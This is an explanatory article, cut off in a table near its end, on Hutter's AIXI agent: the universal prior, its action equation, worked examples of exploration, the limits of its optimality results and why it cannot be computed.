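# AIXI and Monte Carlo AIXI: what an uncomputable ideal agent can and cannot tell us about superintelligence

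## What is AIXI, and how does it choose an action?

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an agent that starts with no knowledge of its surroundings, learns from experience how they work, and acts to collect the most reward it can expect. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000. No computer can carry out the calculation it requires, so it cannot be run as a program. People who reason about superintelligence (a system that far exceeds human ability across nearly all cognitive tasks) cite AIXI as an upper bound. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to reduce the uncertainty about such systems. One is to extrapolate from today's AI, at the risk that superintelligence turns out to look quite different. The other is to start from the theoretical limit of machine intelligence, for which the report uses AIXI. Hutter is one of the report's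 fourteen authors, so this is hardly a neutral endorsement, and the report concedes that modern AI development owes little to the theory.

### Where the definition came from

Hutter first proposed the model in 2000, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, and called it AIξ. The Greek letter ξ (xi) stands for the probability distribution at its centre. In a footnote, he tells readers to pronounce the name "aixi" and to write AIXI when they have no Greek letters. Hutter (2000) presented the theory again that December in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, a report from IDSIA, a research institute near Lugano. A book with the full proofs followed in 2005.

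AIXI is Hutter's proposed definition of the problem of artificial intelligence, which he thought nobody had stated precisely. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) asks the reader to assume unlimited computing power. Optimal chess then becomes trivial, because the rules define winning and a machine can try every continuation. Driving a car or surviving in nature does not become trivial, because even defining those problems is a challenge.

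Marcus Hutter built AIXI from two existing theories, which *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) describes as otherwise unconnected. One is sequential decision theory, which specifies how an agent should act when it already has the right probabilities for everything that might happen. The other is algorithmic information theory, which Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin founded in the 1960s, and which provides a way to predict data without knowing in advance what produced them. AIXI uses the planning rule from decision theory, with Solomonoff's predictions in place of the right probabilities.

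### Actions, percepts and policies

AIXI's setting comes from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by trial and error from rewards. In each cycle, the agent outputs an action and the environment returns a percept, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward. For example, the observation could be a camera image and the reward could be just 0 or 1. The sequence of all actions and percepts so far is the history, and a policy is a rule that gives an action for every history.

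The environment is whatever the agent interacts with. Formally, it is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next percept, given the history and the latest action. Hutter's one structural restriction on the rule is that an action cannot change percepts the agent has already received.

Many familiar tasks can be described this way. In chess, one cycle is one move, and the environment gives a reward of 1 when the agent wins a game and 0 at all other times. In predicting a sequence of bits, the action is a guess at the next bit, and the reward is 1 if the guess was right. Chess also shows why the agent needs a horizon, the number of future steps whose rewards it counts. An agent with a horizon of one step cannot distinguish between most chess moves, since nearly all of them give no immediate reward. Hutter adds that this agent would still play very badly with finer rewards, such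 as rewards for the number of pieces on the board.

Most reinforcement learning theory assumes much more than this. In *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, a doctoral thesis supervised by Hutter, Leike (2016) points out that researchers typically assume the next percept depends only on the last percept and action, and that their algorithms typically rely on visiting every situation many times. Hutter instead treats the whole history as the current situation, so every situation occurs at most once in the agent's life. He imagines actions and percepts that together take about 2¹⁶ bits, a lifetime of about 2³² cycles, and 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible combinations of action and percept, which is far more than the agent could try.

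### Planning with the right probabilities

Suppose first that the agent has the true environment, which Hutter calls μ. The best policy then follows from a procedure called expectimax, which alternates between taking the best action and averaging over the percepts that may follow. Write V(h) for the most reward the agent can expect from history h onward, x for a percept and r(x) for the reward in it. Then

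$$V(h)=\max_{a}\sum_{x}\mu(x\mid h,a)\,\big[\,r(x)+V(hax)\,\big]$$

where hax is the history h with the action a and the percept x added at the end, and V is zero once the horizon is over. The agent works backward. For each history that could precede the last cycle, it computes the expected reward of each action and keeps the highest. These numbers then serve as the values of the outcomes one cycle earlier, and so on back to the present, where the agent takes the action with the highest total.

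Hutter himself says this is unremarkable. If μ is correct, the resulting policy is optimal simply because the procedure picks the maximum. The difficulty is that an agent in an unfamiliar world does not know μ.

### The universal prior

In 1964, Solomonoff proposed a way to set an agent's beliefs about its environment before it has any data. His method starts from a fixed universal Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can run any program given to it as a string of bits. Each program of length n gets the weight 2⁻ⁿ, which is the chance that n flips of a fair coin would spell out exactly that program. A 10-bit program gets a weight of 1/1024, and an 11-bit program gets half that. No valid program for this machine is the beginning of another, so the weights add up to at most 1 and can serve as probabilities.

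The universal prior is the belief that results. The prior probability of a string of data x is the total weight of all programs whose output begins with x:

$$\xi(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x\ldots}2^{-\ell(p)}$$

Here U is the universal machine, and ℓ(p) is the length of program p in bits. Short programs dominate the sum. The Kolmogorov complexity of x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that produces x. That program alone contributes 2^(−K(x)) to the sum, so ξ(x) is at least that large. A string of a million ones has low complexity because a short program can produce it, while a typical random string of the same length can't be produced by any program much shorter than the string itself.

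Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, connects this prior to two old philosophical principles. Giving every program some weight follows Epicurus's advice to keep every hypothesis that is consistent with the evidence. Halving a program's weight for each extra bit of length follows Ockham's preference for the simplest hypothesis.

For an agent, the programs instead read the agent's actions as input and print percepts as output, so each program is a complete candidate for the environment, including its rewards. AIXI's only assumption about its world is that some computable probability rule generates the percepts. If a Turing machine can simulate every physical process, this assumption covers every environment that could physically exist. Genewein and colleagues call that premise a widely accepted conjecture, though they mention the physicist Roger Penrose as a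 dissenter.

### Learning by reweighting

An agent can consider many candidate environments at once by using a Bayesian mixture, which is a weighted average of models. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2010), which introduced a feasible approximation of AIXI, describes how this works. The designer chooses a class of models and a starting weight for each. To predict the next percept, the agent takes the weighted average of the models' predictions. After the percept arrives, the agent updates the weights by Bayes' rule, multiplying each one by the probability its model gave to that percept and then rescaling them all to sum to 1.

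To see how the weights change, suppose a lamp either lights up or stays dark in each cycle, and the agent has two models of it. The first gives the lamp a 50% chance of lighting in each cycle, and the second gives it 90%. The first model starts with a weight of 1/4 and the second, which takes one more bit to describe, with 1/8. Rescaled to sum to 1, these weights are about 67% and 33%. If the lamp then lights three times in a row, the first weight is multiplied by 0.5³ = 0.125 and the second by 0.9³ = 0.729, so the second model now holds about 74% of the total. The agent's probability that the lamp will light next rises from 63% to 80%. The agent learns entirely through this reweighting.

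Let μ be the true environment and K(μ) its Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of its shortest description. Veness and colleagues adapt a proof from Hutter's book to limit the prediction error of an agent that uses the universal mixture. For any sequence of actions, the expected squared differences between the agent's predicted probabilities and the true ones, added up over all cycles, are at most K(μ) times the natural logarithm of 2. For an environment that takes 1,000 bits to describe, that limit is about 693. Because the total stays finite over infinitely many cycles, the errors must approach zero.

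The theorem's guarantee covers only predictions about the actions the agent actually takes. Hutter acknowledges that choosing well would also require accurate predictions about the alternatives. An agent may therefore predict the results of its usual actions perfectly and still be wrong about what an untried button does.

### The equation

With these parts in place, Hutter's definition fits on one line. In cycle t, with m as the last cycle whose reward counts, AIXI takes the action

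$$a_t=\arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{o_t r_t}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\big[r_t+\cdots+r_m\big]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

where a stands for an action, o for an observation, r for a reward and q for a program. The horizon is m − t + 1 cycles. The line is easiest to read from the inside out, which here means from right to left.

The rightmost sum runs over programs. Each program q takes as input a full sequence of actions up to cycle m, made up of the ones the agent has already taken followed by a possible continuation. The sum includes q only if its output matches the percepts the agent has already received, followed by the particular future percepts under consideration. The history therefore filters the programs, because any program that gets even one bit of the past percepts wrong is permanently excluded.

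Each program that reproduces the past percepts contributes its initial weight, 2 to the power of minus its length. This again follows from Bayes' rule, because a deterministic program gives each past percept a probability of either 1 or 0, so its weight either stays the same or drops to zero. The equation omits the rescaling that would make the weights sum to 1, since dividing every action's score by the same number doesn't change which action scores highest.

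The terms in square brackets add up to the total reward in the imagined future, from the present cycle to the last one counted. They leave out past rewards because no choice can affect those now.

The alternating sums and maxima on the left are the expectimax procedure from before, with the universal mixture in place of μ. The maximum over the action in cycle t + 1 is inside the sum over the percept of cycle t, so the agent chooses that action after seeing the percept. AIXI therefore computes a tree of contingent choices (if this happens, do that) rather than a fixed list of moves. The leftmost "arg max" returns the action at the root of the tree. The agent performs it, receives a real percept, and repeats the whole calculation with a history one cycle longer.

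The equation contains no list of facts about the world and no separate component for reasoning, memory or curiosity. Hutter holds that these abilities emerge from maximising expected reward alone, because an agent without them would collect less reward.

### Environments that involve chance

Every program in that equation is deterministic: the same actions always produce the same percepts. An environment with dice in it seems to fall outside. It does not, and one can rewrite the last sum to make this visible:

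$$\sum_{\rho}2^{-K(\rho)}\,\rho(o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m\mid a_1\ldots a_m)$$

In this version, ρ ranges over a class of environments that includes all the computable ones, where each environment is a rule that assigns probabilities to percepts. Each contributes the probability it assigns to the percepts multiplied by a weight of 2^(−K(ρ)), where K(ρ) is its Kolmogorov complexity. The rest of the equation is unchanged.

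A coin-flipping environment shows why the two versions agree. In one family of deterministic programs, every program begins with the same c bits, an instruction to print the remaining bits as the percepts. For any sequence of n bits, exactly one program in the family prints it, and that program is c + n bits long. Its weight is 2 to the power of minus (c + n), which equals 2⁻ᶜ times 2⁻ⁿ. The first factor is the weight that the rewritten sum gives to a fair-coin environment whose description takes c bits, and the second is the probability of that sequence under a fair coin. The family of deterministic programs therefore contributes the same weight to each sequence as the single random environment does.

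Veness and colleagues call the two versions formally equivalent. Hutter originally made a slightly weaker claim, that the two sums agree up to a constant factor. Under that claim, the ratio between them stays within fixed limits but could vary from one sequence of percepts to another, so agents built on the two versions might choose differently when two actions are nearly tied. The difference doesn't matter for understanding the agent, and most of the literature uses the versions interchangeably.

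### A worked example with two programs

The full sum has infinitely many programs in it, but two are enough to show how AIXI weighs knowledge against immediate reward. An agent faces two buttons, A and B. Suppose its history has eliminated every program except these:

- q1, which is 2 bits long. A always pays 0.5 and B always pays 0.
- q2, which is 3 bits long. A always pays 0.5 and B always pays 1.

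Their weights are 1/4 and 1/8, which become 2/3 and 1/3 when rescaled to sum to 1. The agent therefore assigns a probability of 2/3 to B being worthless.

With one step left, A is the better choice. It gives a certain reward of 0.5, while B gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/3 and otherwise nothing, for an expected reward of 0.33.

Now let there be n steps left. An agent that stays with A to the end collects n/2. An agent that tries B first finds out at once which program is right. With probability 2/3 it gets nothing on that step, returns to A and collects (n − 1)/2 over the remaining steps. With probability 1/3 it gets 1, stays with B and collects n altogether. The expected total is

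$$\frac{2}{3}\cdot\frac{n-1}{2}+\frac{1}{3}\cdot n=\frac{2n-1}{3}$$

which is larger than n/2 once n exceeds 2.

| Steps left (n) | Stay with A | Try B first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 1.67 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 6.33 |
| 100 | 50.00 | 66.33 |

In every row, the agent has the same beliefs and thinks B is probably worthless. With three or more steps left, it presses B anyway because the information is worth more than the reward it gives up. It does so immediately because q1 and q2 agree about A, so pressing A once before trying B would teach it nothing and lower the expected total by 1/6. For the same reason, an agent that never presses B keeps its odds at two to one forever. It correctly predicts every percept it receives but never learns what B does, which illustrates the limitation of the prediction theorem.

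The lengths of the programs matter as much as the number of steps. If q2 is d bits longer than q1, the same calculation shows that B is worth trying only if n is greater than 2ᵈ. One extra bit requires more than two steps, as above, and ten extra bits require more than 1,024. AIXI will test far-fetched ideas about its environment, but each extra bit of program length doubles the number of steps needed to make the test worthwhile.

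Some tests are not worth making at any horizon. If q1 is changed so that pressing B gives no reward and also shuts off all later reward, trying B first is worth n/3, while staying with A is worth n/2. Leike describes exploration as costly and dangerous because it forfeits rewards and can lead the agent into traps it cannot recover from. AIXI takes both into account, to the extent that its surviving programs include the trap.

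AIXI also does not seek information for its own sake. If we add a third button, C, that pays nothing and shows a new random picture at every press, some learning agents that receive a bonus for novelty could press it indefinitely. AIXI would not press it, because the pictures would never help it choose between A and B. Genewein and colleagues draw the same contrast and add that AIXI stops exploring once it is sufficiently certain about its environment. According to Veness and colleagues, an agent that plans with a mixture will gather information if reducing its uncertainty would lead to higher expected reward. They call this the well-known Bayesian solution to the conflict between exploring and exploiting. The quality of this solution depends on the weights and horizon used in the calculation.

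### What the designer still has to choose

AIXI doesn't have to be tuned to a task, and in that sense Hutter is right to present it as a theory without adjustable parameters. But its equation contains symbols that someone must specify before it determines any action, and Hutter discusses these choices openly.

The designer has to choose the universal machine U. A program's length depends on the machine that runs it, as a text's length depends on its language. In the example, if q2 needed 2 bits on another machine and q1 needed 3, the odds would reverse and AIXI would press B even with a single step left. Hutter considers this dependence slight because any universal machine can imitate any other using an interpreter of fixed size. Complexities on two machines therefore differ by at most a constant, which enough data will outweigh. That is a good argument about the long run, but it's less reassuring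 about the early cycles, since an interpreter of 100 bits can shift the relative weight of two hypotheses by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Genewein and colleagues also think the choice may matter in practice, and Leike proved that an unlucky or malicious choice makes AIXI misbehave drastically, which bears on the claims for its optimality. The designer also has to fix the sets of possible actions and percepts, though Hutter expects no bias from them if they are simple enough.

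Hutter regards the horizon as the only significant arbitrariness in the model. If the agent's lifetime is known, which it usually isn't, the horizon can run to the end of it. A designer can instead discount the future, for example by multiplying each later reward by a further factor of 0.99, but this introduces a time scale of about 100 steps that the theory doesn't justify. The horizon can also grow with the agent's age. Hutter finds some appeal in this, since people seldom seem to plan further ahead than about the number of years they have already lived, but he is uneasy about building in such a limit from the start. He favours a discount based on Kolmogorov complexity, under which the effective horizon grows faster than any computable function.

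An agent that counts all future rewards without limit can end up earning nothing, as an example from Hutter shows. An agent may take l days of holiday once it has worked for √l days in a row, and it earns a reward of 1 for each day of holiday and nothing for work. With a lifetime of 110 days, the best plan is to work for the first 10 days and rest for the other 100. Repeatedly working 2 days and resting 4 would earn a total of only 72 instead of 100. With a lifetime of 1,001,000 days, the best plan is to work for the first 1,000. The longer the life, the later the holiday should begin, and with an endless life it is always better to work one more day. The immortal agent therefore never stops working and earns nothing, the worst result possible. An agent that knows the true environment from the beginning fails in the same way, so the failure is not due to learning. Genewein and colleagues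 agree that for tasks without an end the trade-off between near and distant rewards has no unique solution, and that somebody has to pick one.

How far ahead AIXI looks matters, as the two buttons show. An AIXI that looks only one step ahead in every cycle will always press A, even if it runs for a billion cycles and pressing B once would have doubled its reward.

In the equation, the reward r is a number that arrives with each observation. It may come from the score of a video game or from a person with a keypad, and the formula is the same either way. Hutter explains that the environment sets the reward because humans will eventually be the environment with which the agent communicates, and "we want to dictate what is good and what is wrong". All of the agent's behavior, including its exploration, depends on these rewards. If button A gave the maximum reward of 1 instead of 0.5, B could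 never give more, and AIXI would have no reason to find out what B does.

In his first report, Hutter claimed that the theory formally solves the problem of an unknown goal and an unknown environment. The universal prior is a serious answer to the problem of the unknown environment. But AIXI handles an unknown goal only in the sense that it will learn which behaviour brings reward, and someone else has to make sure that the reward goes to the behaviour they want.

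## In what sense is AIXI optimal?

According to Veness and colleagues, Hutter's 2005 book rigorously shows that AIXI is "optimal in many different senses of the word". They add that the agent will rapidly learn an accurate model of its environment and then act optimally. A theorem supports the claim about learning, at least for the parts of the environment that the agent sees, but Hutter and several of his collaborators have shown that the agent does not always act optimally.

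### Prediction

AIXI's best guarantee is the limit on its total squared prediction error, which is about 693 for an environment of 1,000 bits. In symbols:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\sum_{x}\big(\mu(x\mid h_t,a_t)-\xi(x\mid h_t,a_t)\big)^2\;\le\;K(\mu)\ln 2$$

Here h_t is the history before cycle t, a_t is the action in that cycle, and 𝔼 is the average over the histories that the true environment μ can produce.

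The proof bounds the squared error in each cycle by the expected logarithm of a ratio, μ's probability for the percept divided by ξ's. Adding logarithms multiplies the ratios, so these bounds sum to the expected logarithm of the same ratio for the entire sequence of percepts. The mixture ξ contains μ with a weight of 2^(−K(μ)), so it gives every sequence at least that fraction of the probability that μ gives it. The ratio for the entire sequence is therefore at most 2^(K(μ)), and its natural logarithm is at most K(μ) ln 2.

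The same argument works for small mixtures. In the lamp example, the model with a 90% chance of lighting started with a weight of 1/3. If that model is true, the agent's expected total error is at most ln 3, or about 1.10, however long it watches the lamp. Its first prediction, 63% instead of 90%, contributes 0.14 to that total.

The guarantee depends little on the choice of universal machine. Switching to one that needs a 100-bit interpreter adds at most about 69 to the limit. Genewein and colleagues add that, averaged over all computable environments, no predictor has a lower cumulative error than Solomonoff's.

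But the theorem bounds only how much data the agent needs and ignores the computation required to evaluate ξ. It also doesn't establish when the errors will occur. An environment whose rules change after a million cycles may take only a few dozen more bits to describe than one whose rules never change, so the agent can predict almost perfectly for a million cycles and then be badly wrong.

Leike proves a counterpart for rewards, with the same limitation. While the agent follows a policy, its estimate of that policy's value (the expected reward from following it) converges to the true value, but its estimates for policies it doesn't follow can stay wrong forever.

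### Expected reward

AIXI maximises expected reward averaged over all computable environments, with each environment weighted by the universal prior. Genewein and colleagues call this the precise sense in which AIXI is optimal, and note that AIXI doesn't get the highest reward in every individual environment. AIXI is optimal in this sense by definition, because its equation selects the actions that maximise this average.

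No agent can do best in every environment. In an example that Leike takes from Hutter's book, an agent has to choose between two actions at the start. In one environment, the first action leads to a reward of 1 in every later cycle and the second leads to 0 forever. In the other environment, the two are swapped. Whichever action the agent chooses, it gets 0 forever in one of them. An agent therefore has to trade some environments off against others. Averaging over environments is a sensible way to do this, but the result depends on how they are weighted.

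### The Legg-Hutter measure

The same average is the basis of a formal measure of intelligence, which Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They collected definitions from many fields and condensed them into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." The formula for the score of a policy π is

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\nu}2^{-K(\nu)}\,V_{\nu}^{\pi}$$

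where ν ranges over the computable environments and V is the reward that π can expect in ν over its lifetime, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Simple environments count for more, as in the universal prior.

AIXI gets the highest score by construction. The sum of π's values across all environments, with these weights, is its expected reward in the universal mixture, and AIXI is defined as the policy that maximises this reward. Its top score is therefore not independent evidence that AIXI is intelligent. Legg and Hutter write that their measure derives from the ordering of agents in Hutter's work on AIXI.

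No policy scores exactly 0 or 1, because the sum includes an environment that always gives a reward of 1 and another that always gives 0. The lowest score belongs to a version of AIXI that minimises reward. No computable policy can equal AIXI's score, but some come arbitrarily close. If each later reward counts for 1% less than the one before, a policy that follows a table of AIXI's actions for the first 1,000 cycles scores within 0.00005 of AIXI, whatever it does afterwards. Such a table exists mathematically, but nobody knows how to fill it in. Legg and Veness point out in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) that an algorithm can only approach the true score in the limit, which makes it hard to turn the measure into a practical test.

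*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses relating intelligence to performance in many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor that motivates the weights. This objection is serious because a different set of weights can completely reverse the ranking.

### The dogmatic prior

In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) constructed universal priors that make AIXI behave absurdly. The most instructive, the dogmatic prior, can make AIXI follow almost any policy the designer chooses.

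For any computable policy π, such as always pressing the same button, we can define an environment that behaves exactly like the ordinary universal mixture as long as the agent follows π. The first time the agent deviates, the reward drops to 0 and stays there forever. Leike and Hutter call this hell. The environment belongs to the class that AIXI considers, so a universal prior has to give it some weight, and the definition of a universal prior allows that weight to be very large.

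Suppose the agent assigns probability 0.99 to this punishing environment and 0.01 to the ordinary mixture, and that π yields a reward of 0.5 per step out of a maximum of 1. Following π is worth 0.5, because both environments give the same rewards while the agent follows π. If the agent departs from π, from then on it gets nothing with probability 0.99 and at most 1 per step with probability 0.01. Departing is therefore worth at most 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01, so the agent follows π.

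Experience never corrects this belief while the agent follows π, because both hypotheses give the same probability to every percept. Bayes' rule therefore multiplies both weights by the same number, and the odds stay at 99 to 1 however long the agent continues. Only deviating from π could show that the punishment is imaginary, and the agent will not deviate unless the value of π falls to about 0.01, leaving little reward to lose.

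A dogmatic prior also has little effect on prediction, even though it is enough to fix the agent's behaviour for life. Leike and Hutter calculate that, for a threshold of 0.01, programs for the original machine become at most 7 bits longer when they run on a machine with such a prior. This raises the limit on total prediction error by about 5.

This can happen even in very easy tasks. Suppose the agent earns a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and π gets only every third bit right. An AIXI that is dogmatic about π will also get only a third right, which is worse than tossing a coin. On a row of slot machines, AIXI can get stuck on any machine that pays anything.

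The result is stronger if the agent has a finite lifetime. For every policy π, there is then a universal prior under which AIXI follows exactly π. This is because the number of possible histories is finite, and π has positive value in each of them, since the mixture always includes some environments that give high reward. The designer can therefore set the threshold below the smallest of these values. So knowing that an agent with a finite lifetime is AIXI for some universal prior doesn't rule out any behavior.

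Leike and Hutter also found a prior under which every policy is optimal. For a lifetime of m steps with two possible actions, they define a machine on which every program begins with m extra bits. Each bit determines whether the machine flips the corresponding action before the environment receives it. All strings of m bits have equal weight, so the environment is equally likely to receive any sequence of actions, whichever ones the agent chooses. The agent therefore expects the same rewards whatever it does. Leike and Hutter regard this machine as unnatural because it has no programs of m bits or fewer and a different lifetime requires a different machine.

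### Intelligence scores and Pareto optimality

Because of these priors, the Legg-Hutter measure can't be considered objective. Leike and Hutter show that an AIXI built with one universal prior can score arbitrarily close to the minimum when another universal prior supplies the weights. An AIXI with a fixed prior can also score badly if the weights are chosen against it. For example, if nearly all the weight is on an environment that gives reward 0 forever after AIXI's first action and 1 forever after any other first action, AIXI scores almost 0 and any agent that starts differently scores almost 1. Conversely, every computable policy, including the policy of doing nothing, scores close to the maximum under some universal prior.

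Pareto optimality is a weaker kind of optimality that doesn't involve weights. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and strictly better in at least one. Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI has this property, whichever universal prior it uses, but every other policy has it too, so it doesn't distinguish AIXI from them.

To see why, suppose some rival does at least as well as π in every environment and better in at least one. The two must choose different actions after some history. Consider an environment that replays this history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes π's action and 0 forever if it takes any other. A short table is enough to describe this environment, so it is computable. The rival does worse than π there, which contradicts the assumption. Every policy is therefore Pareto optimal, even a terrible one, so the theorem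 that AIXI is Pareto optimal doesn't distinguish it from any other policy.

### Optimality in the long run

Even a more reasonable prior than these would not guarantee that AIXI eventually learns to act well in every environment. An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every environment of the class, the value of its policy converges to the best value achievable from its current situation. The computer scientist Laurent Orseau showed in 2010 that AIXI is not asymptotically optimal under any universal prior.

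Leike's version of the proof uses an environment with two buttons. Button A always gives a reward of 0.5. Button B starts a run of steps without reward, long enough that the agent gives almost no weight to rewards after it, and then returns the agent to where it was. Suppose AIXI pressed B infinitely often. The true value of its policy at those moments would approach zero, and so would its own estimate, because AIXI learns the value of the policy it follows. But AIXI always gives at least some fixed weight w to the environment it is in, where pressing A forever is worth 0.5, so its estimate for pressing A can never fall below 0.5w. Since AIXI always takes the action with the highest estimate, it can press B only finitely many times.

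A second environment is identical up to that point, but from then on B always gives a reward of 1. AIXI has had the same experiences, so it makes the same choices and keeps receiving 0.5 when it could get 1. Orseau calls this the good enough effect. AIXI gave the second environment some weight from the beginning, but too little to make testing B again worthwhile.

*Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) still repeats the claim Orseau disproved, that AIXI eventually behaves optimally in any environment to which it gives a nonzero prior probability. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) acknowledges the failure but attributes it to bad choices of prior, which understates the problem.

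The claim is true in narrower settings, where the class of environments is far smaller than AIXI's. An agent that plans like AIXI does become optimal if its horizon keeps growing and its mixture contains only environments with finitely many states, in which it can always get from any state to any other. Under these conditions, exploration takes up a vanishing share of the agent's future, and no mistake is permanent.

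### Thompson sampling as a repair

Leike, Orseau, Hutter and Tor Lattimore proposed a fix in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016). Thompson sampling is a method from 1933 for choosing between options with unknown payoffs. Their version keeps AIXI's beliefs but changes how the agent acts on them. The agent draws one environment at random, using its current weights as probabilities. It follows the best policy for that environment until the end of its effective horizon (the time containing nearly all the reward it counts). Then it updates its weights and draws again.

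The two buttons from the previous section show the difference. A gives a reward of 0.5, while B gives 0 if program q1 is true and 1 if program q2 is true. If q2 is 10 bits longer, the odds against it are 1,024 to 1, and an AIXI that always looks 1,000 steps ahead will never press B. A Thompson sampler draws q2 with probability 1/1025 each time. Pressing A doesn't change the odds, so the sampler will eventually draw q2 and press B. If q2 is true, it presses B from then on. If q1 is true, it keeps pressing B until the next draw, losing 500 in reward, and then never presses B again.

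A dogmatic prior loses its influence in the same way, because an agent that is 99% sure of hell still has up to a 1% chance, at each draw, of acting as if hell did not exist.

The 2016 paper proves that in every environment in the class, the expected gap between the agent's value and the best possible value converges to zero. In some environments the agent still makes infinitely many mistakes, though at an ever lower rate, and the theorem gives no bound on how long the improvement takes. Regret is the total reward the agent loses compared with the best policy. The paper also proves that regret per step goes to zero if the environment allows the agent to recover from its mistakes and the discounting of future rewards meets some mild conditions.

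Asymptotic optimality is an uncomfortable goal when an agent cannot recover from its mistakes. Once an agent falls into a trap where no action earns any reward, all its actions are equally good, so it counts as optimal from then on. To guarantee asymptotic optimality, an agent must also test every suspected trap in case it contains a large reward. Leike credits the philosopher Toby Ord with the idea that an agent either gets caught in a trap or is not asymptotically optimal. If the hell in the dogmatic prior is real, the Thompson sampler, unlike AIXI, will end up in it.

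Exploring this much can lose more reward than it gains, even without traps. Leike compares the two agents on a row of levers. Suppose one lever always gives a reward of 0.99, one of 1,000 others gives 1, and the rest give nothing. Over 1,000 pulls, AIXI stays with the first lever and earns 10 less than an agent that knew the best lever from the start. A Thompson sampler tries about 500 levers before it finds the best one, and earns about 500 less. Not searching for the best lever is sensible here, so AIXI's failure to become optimal in the limit is not always a defect.

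Some randomness seems to be necessary. Lattimore and Hutter proved in 2011 that no deterministic agent can satisfy the strongest version of asymptotic optimality, in which the gap itself goes to zero with probability 1. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) describes an agent that takes a random action in a small fraction of cycles and eventually stays within any chosen margin of the optimum. The proof assumes that the agent's hypotheses include a correct description of the rewards its own behaviour will bring.

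### What survives

In his 2005 book, Hutter wrote, "We expect AIXI to be universally optimal." Leike concludes in his thesis that every remaining optimality result for AIXI is either trivial or dependent on the prior, and that AIXI is therefore a relative theory of intelligence. Leike and Hutter still allow that AIXI may serve as a gold standard for AI.

Finding a natural universal machine and ruling out the perverse ones could support a stronger claim of optimality. Markus Müller tried this in 2010 by studying how easily universal machines can simulate one another, but the probability distribution he was looking for does not exist. Requiring a machine to have a short interpreter on some reference machine still leaves the reference machine to be chosen. Asymptotic optimality does not depend on a prior, but it ignores any finite stretch of time, so an agent can act badly for its first billion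 years and still qualify. Leike ends his chapter on optimality without settling what a good criterion would be.

AIXI has much stronger guarantees for prediction than for action. Whichever universal machine defines its prior, AIXI learns to predict the results of its own actions, and changing the machine adds at most a constant to the bound on its errors. But how well it acts depends on the prior, and no amount of experience is guaranteed to correct a bad one.

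## Why can AIXI not be computed, and what do computable versions cost?

No program can calculate AIXI's actions, however fast the hardware. Hutter and others have defined weaker agents and predictors that a program can calculate, but the known methods take more steps than any computer could perform.

### The halting problem

To check whether a program belongs in the sum in AIXI's equation, a computer can run it until it prints either all the right percepts or a wrong one. But some programs run forever without printing anything more, and they look the same as programs that are just slow. Telling the two apart is called the halting problem, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do it in every case.

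A computer can still approach the sum from below. It runs all the programs in parallel, gives each one more and more steps, and adds a program's weight when its output matches the data. The total never falls, and it converges to the true value. If the total is 0.30 after a billion steps, the true value is at least 0.30, but a 3-bit program that has printed nothing so far might still add 0.125. Predictions are harder to approximate because each one is a ratio of two such totals. Both totals can keep rising, so the ratio can move in either direction.

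This shows only that one method never finishes, but *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that every method fails. Suppose a program could compute AIXI's policy. A second program could then use it to run an environment where the reward is 0 as long as the agent does what AIXI would do, and 1 forever after the first deviation. This environment is computable, so AIXI gives it some fixed positive weight w. When AIXI acts in it, the reward is always 0. AIXI learns to predict the results of its own policy, so its estimate of that policy's value falls towards 0. Its estimate for deviating never falls below w, because deviating would earn the full reward if this environment is the real one. AIXI would therefore eventually have to deviate from its own policy, which is a contradiction.

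The proof works for every universal machine. It shows that no single program can take an arbitrary lifetime as input and return the right policy. A program can still exist for one particular finite lifetime, because AIXI's policy is then a finite table that some program contains.

### Guesses that never become final

Some uncomputable problems are harder than others. A problem is limit-computable if an algorithm can make a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer, even if there is no general way to tell when it has settled. Deciding whether a program ever stops is limit-computable, because an algorithm can guess no, run the program, and switch to yes if it stops. Deciding whether a program will keep printing forever is harder. Each new symbol suggests that it will and each long silence suggests that it won't, but no algorithm's guesses settle on the right answer for every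 program.

Logicians sort such problems into levels called the arithmetical hierarchy. An ordinary computer can solve the problems on level 1. Level 2 contains the limit-computable problems, which are the hardest that an ordinary computer can solve by successive guesses. A computer could solve them outright if it had an oracle, an imaginary device that can determine whether any ordinary program halts. Level 3 needs a stronger oracle that can do the same for programs that use the first oracle, and each higher level needs a stronger one still. Leike and Hutter demand that an ideal agent be limit-computable because they think a model above level 2 would be useless as a guide to practical research.

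They calculate how high AIXI can be in the hierarchy, both for exactly optimal policies and for ε-optimal ones, whose expected reward is always less than a chosen margin ε below the best possible:

| Version of AIXI | Exactly optimal | ε-optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Finite lifetime | at most level 3 | level 2 |
| Infinite horizon, original definition | at most level 4 | at most level 3 |
| Infinite horizon, revised definition | at most level 3 | level 2 |

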